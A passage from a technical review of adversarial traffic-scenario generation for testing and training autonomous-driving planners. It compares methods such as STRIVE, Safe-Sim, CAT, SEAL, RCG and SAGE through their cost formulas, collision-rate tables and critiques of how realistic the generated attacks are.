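But the escape search has access to the whole future of the scene. In one published example, it avoids a later collision in a roundabout by keeping the car from entering, although nothing at that point indicates danger. KING's rule-based expert has to react as the scene unfolds, so its successes are better evidence that a planner could have avoided the crash.

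The filter can also reject scenes that are hard but solvable. Rempe and colleagues tried many settings of their rule-based planner on the scenes the filter kept and on those it discarded because the search found no escape. On average, 29.8% of settings avoided a collision in the kept scenes, compared with 11.8% in the discarded ones.

### Results on two planners

The replay planner repeats the human driver's recorded path. The rule-based planner predicts where other vehicles will go along their lanes, then chooses the path that covers the most distance at an acceptable risk. It re-plans five times a second but can't change lanes.

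| Planner | Scenes | Collision rate | Escape found | Relative speed at impact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replay | Attacked | 43.7% | 82.4% | 7.8 m/s |
| Rule-based | Original | 1.2% | Not tested | 8.5 m/s |
| Rule-based | Attacked | 27.4% | 86.8% | 9.7 m/s |

For the rule-based planner, this amounts to about 118 solvable collisions from 1,200 recordings. Keeping the recorded past makes the scenes more credible, but about nine in ten recordings yield no solvable collision.

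The test of the rule-based planner is only partly closed loop. The planner reacts during each drive, but the other vehicles follow paths fixed before the drive starts. If the planner brakes, an attacking vehicle can't adjust until the next round of the search.

Head-on collisions were the most common type. This probably has more to do with the two planners than with traffic, since neither planner can swerve.

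### How plausible the attacks are

Rempe and colleagues compared STRIVE with a baseline modelled on AdvSim. The baseline directly optimises the acceleration and turning of one attacker chosen in advance, with penalties for harsh movements and for hitting anything other than its target. The results cover 139 scenes in which both methods made the replay planner collide. They include the negative log-likelihood, which is lower for movements that are more likely under the traffic model.

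| Measure | Baseline | STRIVE |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker's average acceleration | 2.00 m/s² | 0.98 m/s² |
| Attackers leaving the road | 16.5% | 10.8% |
| Distance from nearest recorded trajectory | 0.97 m | 0.72 m |
| Negative log-likelihood | 963 | 323 |
| Escape found | 73.4% | 83.5% |

STRIVE does better on every measure. The lower acceleration and the shorter distance from recorded trajectories are the best evidence, because they don't depend on STRIVE's own model. The difference in how often vehicles leave the road comes to only eight scenes. Cao and colleagues asked human drivers to judge AdvDO's attacks, but nobody did so for the attacks compared here.

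The likelihood score is less convincing, because STRIVE optimises it and the baseline doesn't, and because a low score doesn't necessarily mean realistic driving. In 33 scenes with the rule-based planner, the non-attacking vehicles averaged 341 when STRIVE kept them near their recorded movements. When Rempe and colleagues removed the term that kept them there, the average fell to 22. The traffic model therefore assigns real driving a much lower likelihood than the movements STRIVE produces without that term.

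Even without an attack, 10.6% of the traffic model's predicted paths left the road, nearly the same share as for STRIVE's attackers.

Another comparison suggests that STRIVE may loosen the prior on the attacker more than necessary. In a version without the L_init term, applying the prior equally to every vehicle reduced the collision rate only from 34.6% to 30.5%. In the 33 shared scenes, the attacker's negative log-likelihood fell from 579 to 89, and its acceleration and distance from recorded trajectories fell slightly. Many planner failures evidently don't require a very unusual attacker.

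STRIVE has trouble finding failures that depend on behavior rare in the recorded traffic. Rempe and colleagues give the example of a parked car pulling out, which is a realistic danger but appears so seldom in the recordings that the model assigns it a very low probability. When no vehicle is well placed to attack, the search sometimes sends one across ground where cars can't drive.

### Tuning the rule-based planner

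Rempe and colleagues then used STRIVE's scenes to improve the planner. They tried 432 combinations of planner settings, such as top speed and accepted collision risk, and picked the one with the fewest collisions. They tested it on new scenes, leaving out attacked scenes in which every combination led to a collision.

| How the planner was tuned | Collisions, ordinary scenes | Collisions, attacked scenes | Impact speed, attacked scenes |
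|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary scenes only | 4.6% | 68.6% | 10.5 m/s |
| Ordinary and attacked scenes | 6.0% | 51.4% | 13.9 m/s |
| Separate settings for danger | 4.6% | 54.3% | 10.9 m/s |

Tuning on both kinds of scene reduced collisions under attack but made ordinary driving worse, and the remaining crashes happened at higher speeds. The third version avoids most of this downside. It uses a network that takes the last two seconds of traffic as input and switches to a second group of settings when a crash seems likely.

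More than half of the attacked scenes still ended in a collision. Detecting danger sooner wouldn't have helped much, because a version of the planner that automatically switched settings two seconds before the expected crash also collided in 54.3% of them. The percentages fit a test of 35 attacked scenes. If that was the number, the separate settings prevented only five collisions. Rempe and colleagues don't report a new attack on the tuned planner.

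The more useful result for a developer may be the list of scenes in which no combination of settings could prevent a collision. These included most of the head-on collisions and collisions from behind, which pointed to the planner's inability to change lanes.

### How guided diffusion works

To train a diffusion model, a program adds random noise to recorded trajectories in many small steps until only noise remains. A network learns to estimate the original trajectory from a noisy version. The model can then generate a new trajectory by starting with pure noise and removing it step by step.

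*Guided Conditional Diffusion for Controllable Traffic Simulation* (2022) used this process to simulate traffic, with hand-written objectives to guide the result. In 2024, Chang, Pittaluga and colleagues, in *Safe-Sim*, added an objective that makes one vehicle attack the ego vehicle. At each step k, their method changes the network's estimate of the clean trajectory, τ̂₀, to

τ̃₀ = τ̂₀ − α Σₖ ∇J(τ̂₀),

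where J is the cost, α sets the strength of the guidance and Σₖ is the amount of noise at that step. The early changes are large and can determine whether the van merges ahead of the ego vehicle or behind it. The later ones are small. Because the network continues to remove noise after each change, it can smooth out an awkward movement.

The cost is

J = ρ(J_coll + J_v + J_ttc) + J_route + J_Gauss.

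The terms in brackets draw the attacker towards the ego vehicle and control their relative speed and time to collision. The weight ρ switches these terms on for the attacker and off for other vehicles. J_route keeps vehicles near their routes, and J_Gauss keeps them apart. Safe-Sim can choose its attacker with a soft minimum like STRIVE's, as Chang, Pittaluga and colleagues explain in their *Supplementary Material*.

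Safe-Sim generates 3.2 seconds of movement at a time and re-plans twice a second. If the ego vehicle brakes, the attacker and the surrounding traffic can all respond, which they can't do during a drive in STRIVE.

#### Why the prior cannot rule anything out

Pal, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *One Diffusion Model, Two Roles*, describe the aim of guidance as drawing trajectories from

p(x) ∝ q(x) exp(−β E(x)).

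Here q(x) is the probability of trajectory x in the learned traffic model, E(x) is the hand-written cost and β is its strength. Suppose waiting is 1,000 times more likely than a dangerous cut-in under the learned model. If the cut-in's cost is 7 lower than that of waiting and β is 1, the two become about equally likely, because exp(7) is about 1,100. Doubling β makes the cut-in about 1,200 times more likely than waiting.

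The learned model therefore penalises some attacks without ruling any out. Its estimates are also least reliable for rare manoeuvres, because it has learned from few examples of them. SaFeR's shortlist of likely movements avoids part of this problem.

### Safe-Sim's closed-loop tests

Chang and colleagues compared Safe-Sim with STRIVE and with their own version of DiffScene, an earlier diffusion method. All three attacked STRIVE's rule-based planner in nuScenes scenes.

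| Method | Collision rate | Attackers leaving the road | Realism score | Time per scene |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe-Sim | 43.2% | 11.4% | 0.38 | 105 s |
| STRIVE | 36.4% | 11.4% | 0.85 | 427 s |
| DiffScene | 18.2% | 9.0% | 0.52 | 105 s |

The realism score compares the distributions of acceleration and jerk in simulation with those in recorded driving, and zero would mean they are identical. Safe-Sim is clearly faster than STRIVE and has a better realism score. Its collision rate is also higher, but this is weak evidence of an advantage because the percentages are consistent with only three more collisions in a test of 44 scenes.

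The realism score averages over every vehicle except the ego vehicle, so one strange attacker among many ordinary cars has little effect on it. It also measures only how smoothly vehicles move, so a van that drifts gently into oncoming traffic could score well.

When Chang and colleagues removed the two terms that keep vehicles on their routes and away from each other, the share of scenes in which attackers left the road rose from 13.8% to 23.1%, and the collision rate rose from 23.9% to 53.5%. The realism score stayed at 0.58. Although the model had learned from real traffic, it relied heavily on hand-written penalties to keep attackers on the road.

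#### What the learned model does improve

The learned model makes movements more drivable. Safe-Sim can start from a simple hand-designed path that would cause a chosen type of collision, add noise to it and let the model remove the noise. Chang and colleagues found that the unprocessed paths reached sideways accelerations of 17.5 m/s², far beyond what tyres can hold. Adding and removing noise over a fifth of the usual steps brought this down to 2.3 m/s², but it also cut the collision rate by nearly half, from 26.8% to 14.6%.

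This correction matters more in Safe-Sim than in STRIVE. Safe-Sim controls a vehicle's turning rate directly instead of using a bicycle model, so its motion equations allow a car to turn on the spot.

#### Five planners

Chang and colleagues also attacked five planners, mostly to show that the method doesn't depend on one planner design. The table separates collisions with the attacker from collisions with other vehicles.

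| Planner | Hit the attacker | Hit another vehicle |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligent Driver Model, a car-following rule | 49.3% | 58.2% |
| Behaviour cloning, a network that imitates drivers | 38.8% | 37.3% |
| STRIVE's rule-based planner | 34.3% | 37.3% |
| PDM-Closed, winner of a 2023 planning contest | 26.9% | 50.7% |
| BITS, part learned and part rule-based | 16.4% | 19.4% |

Four of the five planners hit other vehicles more often than they hit the attacker. An attack may cause these collisions indirectly, by making the planner swerve or brake, but the simulated traffic may also be at fault. Chang and colleagues don't report how often the planners collided without an attacker, so the table doesn't show which explanation is right. They also acknowledge that some of the collisions aren't the ego vehicle's fault.

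### Attacks on diffusion planners in nuPlan

Pal and colleagues used the same diffusion model to drive the ego vehicle and to generate attacks on it. They ran the attacks in the nuPlan simulator on fast roads, where a sudden cut-in leaves little time to react.

The researchers wrote a separate penalty for each manoeuvre. For a cut-in, the penalty is the attacker's average squared distance from the centre of the ego vehicle's lane. For braking, the penalty applies when the attacker travels further than a slowing vehicle would. By choosing the penalty, the researchers decide which mistake the attacking driver makes, and the learned model fills in the details of the movement.

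For attacks at junctions, the researchers used a cost based on time to collision, like Safe-Sim's. They found that it often led to abrupt or unavoidable crashes because it drew the attacker towards the ego vehicle's current position. They changed it to aim for where the ego vehicle would be a short time later, which makes the attacks more realistic and gives the planner more time to respond.

The main test combined a cut-in with braking in 25 scenes. The nuPlan score, out of 100, combines safety, progress and comfort. The second planner is a modified version of the first whose network combines road and traffic information earlier.

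| Planner | Score without attack | Score under attack | At-fault collisions without attack | At-fault collisions under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion Planner | 80.5 | 67.3 | 4% | 23% |
| Modified version | 84.7 | 54.0 | 4% | 26% |

These results are more informative than a plain collision rate because they count only collisions that are the ego vehicle's fault. The attacks expose a weakness in both planners. In the examples that Pal and colleagues examined, both relied on braking instead of trying to steer around the danger.

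Pal and colleagues also conclude that the planner with the better ordinary score was less robust, but the evidence for this is thin. The difference between 23% and 26% is less than one scene out of 25, although the gap in overall scores is much larger. The modified version also wasn't clearly the better planner, since the two scored 83.1 and 82.8 with reactive traffic on the full set of scenes from which the 25 came.

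The attacking vehicles started from recorded positions, so the arrangement of traffic didn't have to be invented. But Pal and colleagues hand-picked scenes in which a vehicle was already well placed to cut in or brake. The collision rates therefore apply only to scenes unusually favorable to an attack, and the researchers say they can't rule out selection bias.

Their realism scores for the attacks were 0.38 and 0.36, which they describe as comparable to Safe-Sim's, but they scored only the attacker, while Safe-Sim averages its score over all the surrounding traffic. Scoring the attacker alone is a better test, but the difference makes the two methods' scores hard to compare.

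### The cost of stronger guidance

In *Proposal-Conditioned Latent Diffusion for Closed-Loop Traffic Scenario Generation*, Phoolari, Kara and colleagues (2026) measured how realism changes as an attack becomes more aggressive. Like STRIVE, their method represents each vehicle's future with 32 numbers. It generates these numbers by diffusion, starting from a predictor's forecasts instead of pure noise, so it needs only five steps, compared with Safe-Sim's 100. They tested three guidance strengths on 100 scenes in Waymax.

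| Guidance | Ego vehicle hit by attacker | Attackers leaving the road | Realism score | Impact speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 18.9% | 2.8% | 0.53 | 4.2 m/s |
| Medium | 33.6% | 3.9% | 0.58 | 6.1 m/s |
| Strong | 47.8% | 5.8% | 0.66 | 7.8 m/s |

Every increase in collisions came with less realistic driving. This follows from the guidance formula, since stronger guidance moves the results further from the learned traffic. A guided method's collision rate therefore means little unless researchers also report the attacker's realism at the same guidance strength.

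#### Replacing the collision cost with instructions

In *AnchorDrive*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) tried to avoid writing a new cost function for every kind of attack. A user describes the attack in ordinary language, and a large language model drives the vehicles to carry it out. The language model then picks a few important positions and times from the result, and a diffusion model generates smoother trajectories that pass close to them.

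On recorded German motorway traffic, AnchorDrive's smoothing step reduced the collision rate from 91% to 86%. A competing method, in which a language model writes the cost function, caused collisions in only 69% of scenes, but its speeds and accelerations were closer to the recordings, with an average difference of 0.72 compared with 1.15 for AnchorDrive.

AnchorDrive still uses hand-written penalty terms to keep vehicles on the road and prevent other collisions. Its 86% collision rate measures how often the system can stage a requested crash. That rate can't be compared with those of STRIVE or Safe-Sim, because the language model drives the ego vehicle as well as the attacker. To find out whether a real planner would fail, a developer would have to let it drive the ego vehicle and react to the attacker.

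## CAT and its successors: choosing an attack from predicted behaviour

STRIVE and Safe-Sim take about two to seven minutes to build one attack. That is fast enough for testing but too slow for training a driving policy (the network that controls the ego vehicle) by trial and error, which takes thousands of scenes. Hanselmann and colleagues avoided this problem by fine-tuning on a fixed set of KING's attacks, but a policy may learn to avoid those attacks and stay vulnerable to others. *CAT* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2023) makes new attacks throughout training. It takes 32 candidate trajectories from a motion predictor and replays the one with the highest score, instead of optimising a trajectory.

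### How CAT scores a candidate

CAT starts from a max-min objective:

max_π min_{f ∈ F} J(π, f)

Here π is the driving policy, f is the behaviour of the traffic, F is the set of realistic behaviours, and J is the policy's expected total reward. The reward at each step is the distance gained towards the destination, minus a penalty for a collision. The inner search looks for the behaviour in F that lowers J most, and training then adjusts the policy to raise J.

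Zhang and colleagues simplify the inner search by assuming that the policy always heads for its destination and that a collision ends the drive. Traffic can then lower the reward only by causing a collision. The search therefore looks for the attacker's trajectory, Y_att, that is most probable given that a collision happens. By Bayes' rule, this means maximising

P(Y_att | X) × Σ P(Y_ego | Y_att, X) × P(collision | Y_ego, Y_att),

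where X is the map and the first second of recorded traffic, and the sum covers the possible ego paths, Y_ego. CAT estimates the factors as follows:

- Plausibility, P(Y_att | X), comes from DenseTNT, a predictor trained on recorded traffic. DenseTNT proposes likely end points and draws a path to each. CAT uses the probability of the end point as the probability of the whole trajectory.
- The ego response, P(Y_ego | Y_att, X), comes from the policy's last five drives through the same scene. CAT weights each drive by how likely the policy was to choose those actions.
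- The collision likelihood is 0.99^k if the two vehicles' outlines first overlap at time step k, and zero if they never do. The discount reflects the predictor's growing uncertainty. A collision in the last of the 80 steps counts 45% as much as an immediate one.

Suppose the attacker is a van on a slip road, and CAT has stored two ego paths. The ego vehicle holds its speed on path 1, which has a weight of 0.7, and slows down on path 2, which has a weight of 0.3.

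| Candidate | Plausibility | Hits path 1 | Hits path 2 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gentle merge | 0.30 | At step 40 | Never | 0.30 × 0.7 × 0.99⁴⁰ = 0.140 |
| Sharp cut-in | 0.10 | At step 20 | At step 25 | 0.10 × (0.7 × 0.99²⁰ + 0.3 × 0.99²⁵) = 0.081 |

CAT replays the gentle merge because it is three times as plausible as the sharp cut-in, although it hits only one of the paths. The choice of attack changes as the policy improves. If the policy learns to slow down near slip roads and the weights on the paths change to 0.2 and 0.8, the gentle merge scores 0.040 and the sharp cut-in 0.079, so CAT switches to the cut-in.

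### What replaying the trajectory hides

Zhang and colleagues split the probability into these factors by assuming that the ego vehicle responds to the attacker but not vice versa. CAT can therefore fix the attacker's whole trajectory before the drive starts.

A driver who starts to cut in and sees that the other car isn't slowing will usually brake or pull back, but CAT's van continues regardless. On a real road, some of the resulting collisions would happen only if both drivers were careless, and the policy gets no practice with drivers who give way.

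CAT's score also omits the ego vehicle's reaction to each candidate, which the formula includes. A car would react differently to a gentle merge and a sharp cut-in, but CAT compares every candidate with the same stored paths. The policy drove those paths before it encountered any of the candidates, so its real reaction appears only during the replay.

This shortcut seems to weaken the attacks only slightly. *Preference-Guided Adversarial Policy Optimization for Long-Tail Robust Driving* (2026) describes ADV-0, a later method that also compares candidates with stored paths. Its developers ran 12,800 simulated drives to measure how a reactive policy would fare against each candidate. Using the stored paths, the method identified the more harmful of two candidates 80% of the time. The policy's average reward was 29.9 under the attacks chosen this way, compared with 27.6 under the most harmful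 attacks available.

In *SEAL* (Stoler, Navarro and colleagues, 2024), the attacker follows a chosen trajectory until shortly before the moment of greatest risk, then switches to a second network that strings together short manoeuvres in response to the ego vehicle. SEAL also replaces CAT's collision test with a learned score that predicts how close the vehicles will come and how far the ego vehicle will have to change its path. Policies trained on SEAL's attacks reached their destination in 59% of ordinary scenes, compared with 50% for CAT, and in 38% of difficult recorded scenes, compared with 24% for CAT.

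### Attack success and speed

Zhang and colleagues used 500 nine-second scenes from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset in the MetaDrive simulator, 400 for training and 100 for testing. CAT keeps the first second of each scene as recorded, and the attacker is a vehicle that Waymo had labelled as interacting with the ego vehicle. The starting positions are therefore real, but the method needs scenes that already have a suitable vehicle nearby, whereas later methods insert one.

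The table gives the share of test scenes in which the ego vehicle collided. M2I predicts the motion of interacting vehicles, and Zhang and colleagues adapted it to produce attacks. The Intelligent Driver Model is a rule-based driver.

| Attack | Replayed human path | Intelligent Driver Model | Trained policy | Time per scene |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 34% | 14% | Not applicable |
| M2I | 47% | 41% | 19% | 0.4 s |
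| STRIVE | 85% | 82% | 66% | 153 s |
| CAT, one stored path | 91% | 71% | 62% | 0.7 s |
| CAT, five stored paths | 91% | 86% | 69% | 3.3 s |

With five stored paths, CAT finds only a few more collisions than STRIVE, but it is about 46 times faster. To generate attacks for 10,000 training drives, STRIVE would need nearly 18 days and CAT about nine hours.

Other researchers found CAT's attacks less effective. In tests by Nie and colleagues, CAT caused collisions in 43% of scenes against the Intelligent Driver Model and 30% against a trained policy. They used one stored path and left out 130 of the 500 scenes, mostly because the attacker's recorded trajectory was too short or already left the road. In Stoler and colleagues' tests, CAT's attacks raised the crash rate of a policy trained without attacks from 21% to 46%, an increase of 25 percentage points, compared with 55 in the original experiment.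 The policies differed, so both results could be correct, but CAT's success depends on the policy it attacks.

### Whether the trained policy is safer

Zhang and colleagues trained policies from scratch in four ways. The first used only recorded traffic. The second used attacks generated by a simple rule, which bends the attacker's path through points on the ego vehicle's route. The third used CAT-style attacks generated once, before training, and the fourth used new attacks generated throughout training.

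| Training | Crashes, ordinary scenes | Route completed, ordinary scenes | Crashes, attacked scenes | Route completed, attacked scenes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded traffic | 19.9% | 72.9% | 43.3% | 63.5% |
| Rule-based attacks | 15.6% | 62.4% | 30.3% | 56.7% |
| Attacks generated once | 17.2% | 68.9% | 37.0% | 63.5% |
| Fresh attacks (CAT) | 13.4% | 72.5% | 28.2% | 67.6% |

This test attacks each policy again after training, unlike the retraining experiments with AdvSim, KING and STRIVE. The fall from 43.3% to 28.2% therefore can't be due to old attacks missing a car that has changed its timing. But the new attacks are the same kind the CAT policy trained on, so it is more informative that crashes in ordinary scenes fell by a third with almost no loss of progress.

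The comparison between CAT and attacks generated once in advance is meant to isolate the benefit of fresh attacks, but the attacks also differ in their targets. Those generated in advance targeted the human driver's recorded path, while CAT's targeted the policy's own paths. A fixed set of attacks aimed at a partly trained policy would have separated the effect of fresh attacks from the effect of the target.

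A policy can also fail without crashing, which is the larger problem. Stoler and colleagues trained policies with and without CAT's attacks. Besides crashes, they counted how often the ego vehicle left the road, which ends the drive in MetaDrive. The figures are medians of four training runs, so they don't add up to exactly 100%.

| Test scenes | Training | Reached destination | Crashed | Left the road |
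|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | No attacks | 48% | 21% | 28% |
| Ordinary | CAT | 50% | 15% | 36% |
| Attacked by CAT | No attacks | 32% | 46% | 22% |
| Attacked by CAT | CAT | 32% | 32% | 40% |
| Difficult recorded scenes | No attacks | 28% | 38% | 33% |
| Difficult recorded scenes | CAT | 24% | 38% | 37% |

In attacked scenes, CAT's training reduced crashes by 14 percentage points but increased departures from the road by 18, and the policy reached its destination no more often. In difficult recorded scenes, which most resemble the danger the training is meant to prepare for, crashes didn't fall. Stoler and colleagues used a different learning algorithm from Zhang and colleagues, and the policies they trained performed poorly in every setting, so a more capable policy might benefit more.

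In Nie and colleagues' tests, the CAT policy also drove more slowly in ordinary scenes, averaging 7.2 m/s compared with 9.0 m/s for a policy trained without attacks. It completed fewer routes (67% compared with 72%) but had a lower collision rate (18% compared with 23%). Some of the reduction in collisions may come from general caution rather than better judgement about other drivers.

### Aggressive and impossible motion

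Nie and colleagues object that searching for collisions this aggressively can produce impossible motion, such as a vehicle that spins in place. Zhang and colleagues, however, had described the trajectories as consistent with human driving. Their evidence was a set of example images showing attacks that matched nine types of crash recognised by the US road-safety regulator.

CAT's design allows such motion. The predictor outputs positions and headings directly, and CAT doesn't pass them through a bicycle model, so nothing prevents a car from turning on the spot. The plausibility factor offers limited protection because it rates only the end point, not the route to it. It may not affect the choice at all, since both Stoler and colleagues and Nie and colleagues describe CAT as picking the candidate most likely to collide, without mentioning plausibility. Under that rule, CAT would choose the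 sharp cut-in in the earlier example from the start, because it hits both stored paths.

Nie and colleagues' main evidence is a penalty for unnatural behaviour:

5 S(Δψ, π) + (3/T) Σₜ |ωₜ| / (sₜ + ε), with S(x, m) = ln(1 + exp(|x| − m)).

Here Δψ is the total change in heading, T is the number of time steps, ωₜ and sₜ are the turning rate and speed at each step, and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. A car that drives straight scores 0.2, and a full spin adds about 16. Against a replayed human path, CAT's attacks averaged 8.9, the highest of the methods tested, and KING's averaged 5.9.

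Spinning cars would produce a high average, but other motion could too. The second term divides by speed, so it grows large when a car is almost stationary. If a car moves at 0.1 m/s and its predicted heading fluctuates by half a degree between steps, the term adds nearly 3 points, although the turn would be too small to see. Nie and colleagues don't report how many vehicles spun or how recorded traffic scores on the same formula.

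Stoler and colleagues' measurements don't suggest that spinning is common. They scored how closely the distribution of attackers' turning rates matched the original recordings, with lower scores meaning a closer match. CAT's attacks scored 0.123 and unmodified scenes 0.120. A few spinning cars might not noticeably change such an average, but frequent spinning should have raised it.

There is better evidence that the attacks are aggressive. On the same kind of measure for acceleration, CAT scored 0.305, while unmodified scenes scored 0.020. CAT's collisions happened at an average closing speed of 4.1 m/s, compared with 3.0 m/s for SEAL's. In one published example, CAT's attacker stops and then turns straight into the ego vehicle.

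### RCG: scoring by resemblance to real crashes

Researchers from the group behind SEAL tried to replace the hand-written score with one learned partly from accidents. *RCG* (Real-world Crash Grounding) starts with about 1,000 surveillance videos of traffic accidents. The researchers used existing vision software to estimate each vehicle's trajectory and discarded videos with poor tracking, too little footage before the accident or an unavoidable collision. This left about 144 crashes involving 385 road users, whose manoeuvres they labelled by hand as safe, neutral or unsafe.

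In 83 of the 117 manoeuvres labelled unsafe, the road user neither braked nor swerved. Crashes in these videos often happen because someone fails to react, which is very different from an attacker steering towards its victim.

#### Training the score

A few hundred trajectories are too few to train a network from scratch, so RCG learns in two stages:

1. A network compresses recorded Waymo trajectories into short lists of numbers, called embeddings. An automatic rule labels each trajectory by comparing how dangerous it was with how dangerous it would have been if the vehicle had simply continued in its lane at constant speed. Training moves the embeddings of trajectories with the same label closer together and pushes different labels apart.
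2. The researchers freeze most of the network and adjust a small added part using the crash trajectories and their hand-made labels.

RCG takes the same 32 candidates as CAT and keeps the six that pass closest to the ego vehicle's earlier paths. It then selects the one whose embedding is nearest to those of known unsafe behaviour. These reference examples seem to be Waymo recordings that the automatic rule labelled unsafe. If so, the crashes influence how the network measures similarity, but RCG doesn't compare candidates with them directly.

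#### What changed in training

The researchers put the new score into CAT and SEAL, trained policies on the resulting attacks, and averaged the results over seven kinds of test scene.

| Training | Reached destination | Crashed | Left the road |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attacks | 36.1% | 39.0% | 24.9% |
| CAT | 36.8% | 28.5% | 34.7% |
| CAT with RCG's score | 40.4% | 28.6% | 31.0% |
| SEAL | 39.8% | 31.3% | 28.9% |
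| SEAL with RCG's score | 42.8% | 30.7% | 26.5% |

The 9.2% improvement reported for RCG is relative, and amounts to three or four percentage points. Nearly all of it comes from policies staying on the road more often, and crash rates hardly changed. This may be because RCG's attacks are milder, which gives a policy in training less reason to swerve off the road. The policies tested reached their destination in 39% of scenes against attacks chosen using RCG's score, compared with 32% against CAT's attacks.

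The crash videos seem to help. Without the second stage of training, which uses them, policies trained with SEAL and RCG succeeded in 38.4% of scenes, slightly fewer than with SEAL's own score. Adding that stage raised the success rate to 42.8%. But results varied by several percentage points between training runs, and there were only four runs of each kind.

RCG made the attackers' acceleration more realistic when combined with SEAL, reducing its difference from recorded driving from 0.160 to 0.117. With CAT, the difference fell only from 0.291 to 0.281. Both methods draw on the same predictor, and a better score doesn't help if none of the candidate attacks is realistic.

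RCG replaces one hand-written formula, but the researchers still chose which crashes to include, what counts as unsafe, and how many candidates to keep after the proximity filter, which is a weaker form of the old objective.

### Setting the balance at test time

SAGE, by Nie and colleagues, lets the user decide how aggressive the attacks should be. It trains two versions of the predictor, one aggressive and one cautious, and blends them afterwards.

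#### Training on preferences

SAGE uses preference optimisation, a technique also used to train language models. The network learns from pairs of outputs to make the better one in each pair more likely. SAGE uses formulas, rather than human judgements, to determine which trajectory is better.

For each scene, the predictor generates 32 trajectories. Any trajectory that crosses the edge of the road or hits a background vehicle loses to any that doesn't. Nie and colleagues compare the remaining trajectories by

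w R_adv − (1 − w) P_real,

where P_real combines the behaviour penalty above with penalties for harsh acceleration and fast turning. R_adv is 10(1 − t/T) if the attacker hits the ego vehicle at step t of T, and exp(−0.2d) if it misses, where d is the smallest distance between their centres in metres. A collision halfway through scores 5, and a near miss with the centres 3 metres apart scores 0.55. The aggressive version trains with w = 0.9 and the cautious one with w = 0.1.

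For a preferred trajectory a and a rejected one b, training minimises

−ln σ(β [ln(p(a)/p₀(a)) − ln(p(b)/p₀(b))]),

where p is the probability under the new predictor, p₀ is the probability under the original, σ is the sigmoid function and β is a constant. The loss falls when a gains probability relative to b. Measuring both against the original predictor discourages the new one from drifting too far from recorded traffic.

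At test time, the user picks a setting λ between 0 and 1. SAGE then averages the two networks' internal parameters:

θ = (1 − λ) θ_cautious + λ θ_aggressive.

This works because both networks started from the same predictor and remain similar enough for their average to behave sensibly. The user can change λ without retraining.

#### What the setting changes

The table compares three settings with CAT. The last two columns come from the tests with a replayed human path. The acceleration column measures the difference from recorded driving, so lower values mean a closer match.

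| Attack | Collisions, replayed path | Collisions, trained policy | Behaviour penalty | Acceleration difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAGE, most cautious | 16.3% | 11.2% | 0.33 | 1.46 |
| SAGE, middle | 50.4% | 13.7% | 0.48 | 1.52 |
| SAGE, most aggressive | 76.2% | 28.4% | 1.43 | 2.10 |
| CAT | 94.9% | 30.3% | 8.94 | 1.56 |

The collision rate rises smoothly as the setting becomes more aggressive if the car can't react. Against a trained policy, the first half of the range adds only 2.5 points, and nearly all of the extra collisions come from the more aggressive half.

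At its most aggressive, SAGE is almost as effective as CAT against the trained policy, with a far lower behaviour penalty. But SAGE is trained directly to reduce that penalty, so a low value is expected. Its speed and acceleration are both further from recorded driving than CAT's. Nie and colleagues interpret this to mean that SAGE finds rare but coherent manoeuvres. It could equally mean that SAGE replaces odd turning with hard braking.

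The rule about staying on the road helps, since without it the penalty for crossing solid lines rose from 1.1 to 11.7 and the collision rate against the replayed path fell from 76% to 66%. Treating violations as automatic losses is also simpler than tuning a weight for them, which was one of the difficulties with KING.

#### Training a policy with SAGE

Nie and colleagues also trained driving policies on SAGE's attacks. They made the attacks gradually more frequent and more aggressive, so that the policies could learn ordinary driving first. In ordinary scenes, the SAGE policy completed 77% of its routes and drove at 9.3 m/s, compared with 67% and 7.2 m/s for the CAT policy.

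SAGE wasn't clearly better than CAT at avoiding collisions. In ordinary scenes the collision rates were 16% for SAGE and 18% for CAT, and in scenes attacked by CAT they were 31% and 30%. Both differences are smaller than the variation between training runs. SAGE's policy does reach a similar level of safety without becoming as slow. Some of that benefit may come from the gradual schedule, which CAT could also use with a suitable measure of aggressiveness.

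The user controls only the balance between danger and realism. Nie and colleagues wrote the definitions of both, including limits of 7 m/s² for acceleration and 6 m/s² for sideways acceleration, which is twice the comfort threshold mentioned earlier. They don't identify a setting that corresponds to how dangerous drivers really behave. *From Attacks to Curricula* also objects that preference alignment of this kind doesn't consider whether the ego vehicle could have escaped, so a cut-in that looks smooth and legal can still be unavoidable.

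### Attacking the whole reward

ADV-0, by researchers who also worked on SAGE, returns to CAT's max-min objective. CAT reduces that objective to causing collisions, but a policy can also fail by leaving the road or by stopping at a junction and never moving again. ADV-0 therefore scores each candidate by the policy's estimated total reward, Ĵ, and picks candidates with probability proportional to exp(−Ĵ/τ). When τ is small, it almost always picks the candidate with the lowest Ĵ, and increasing τ makes the other candidates more likely to be picked. ADV-0 reports that an intermediate τ trained the policy best, probably because constant worst cases are too hard for a policy early in training.

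ADV-0 also keeps retraining the predictor while the policy trains, using preference pairs based on the policy's latest drives. This helps with RCG's limitation because the list of candidates itself can change.

*Preference-Guided Adversarial Policy Optimization for Long-Tail Robust Driving* reports a broader test than the earlier papers, with six learning algorithms and five training runs for each. In ordinary scenes, policies crashed in 20.9% of drives without adversarial training, 18.3% with CAT and 15.9% with ADV-0. Averaged over ordinary scenes and four kinds of attack, the rates were 32.0%, 27.9% and 24.0%. CAT therefore helps in ordinary scenes, but less than half as much as Zhang and colleagues measured with one algorithm.

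The developers also tested the policies on recorded scenes with close calls or unusual manoeuvres that no attack generator had altered. With reactive traffic, policies trained without attacks had near misses in 90% of these scenes, compared with 83% for those trained with CAT, 74% with rule-based attacks and 63% with ADV-0. Encouragingly, training on artificial attacks helped with real dangerous traffic, although the rule-based attacks helped more than CAT.

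ADV-0 does not need a separate adversarial objective, but someone still has to write the policy's reward, and the reward's values also determine the attacks. In CAT's experiments, the policy earned 1 point per metre of progress, lost 1 point for a collision and lost 10 for leaving the road. With those values, an attacker that minimises the reward would gain more by forcing the ego vehicle off the road than by hitting it at the same point, even if the collision would be far more dangerous.

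## Adv-BMT and COSTER: where the attacking vehicle starts

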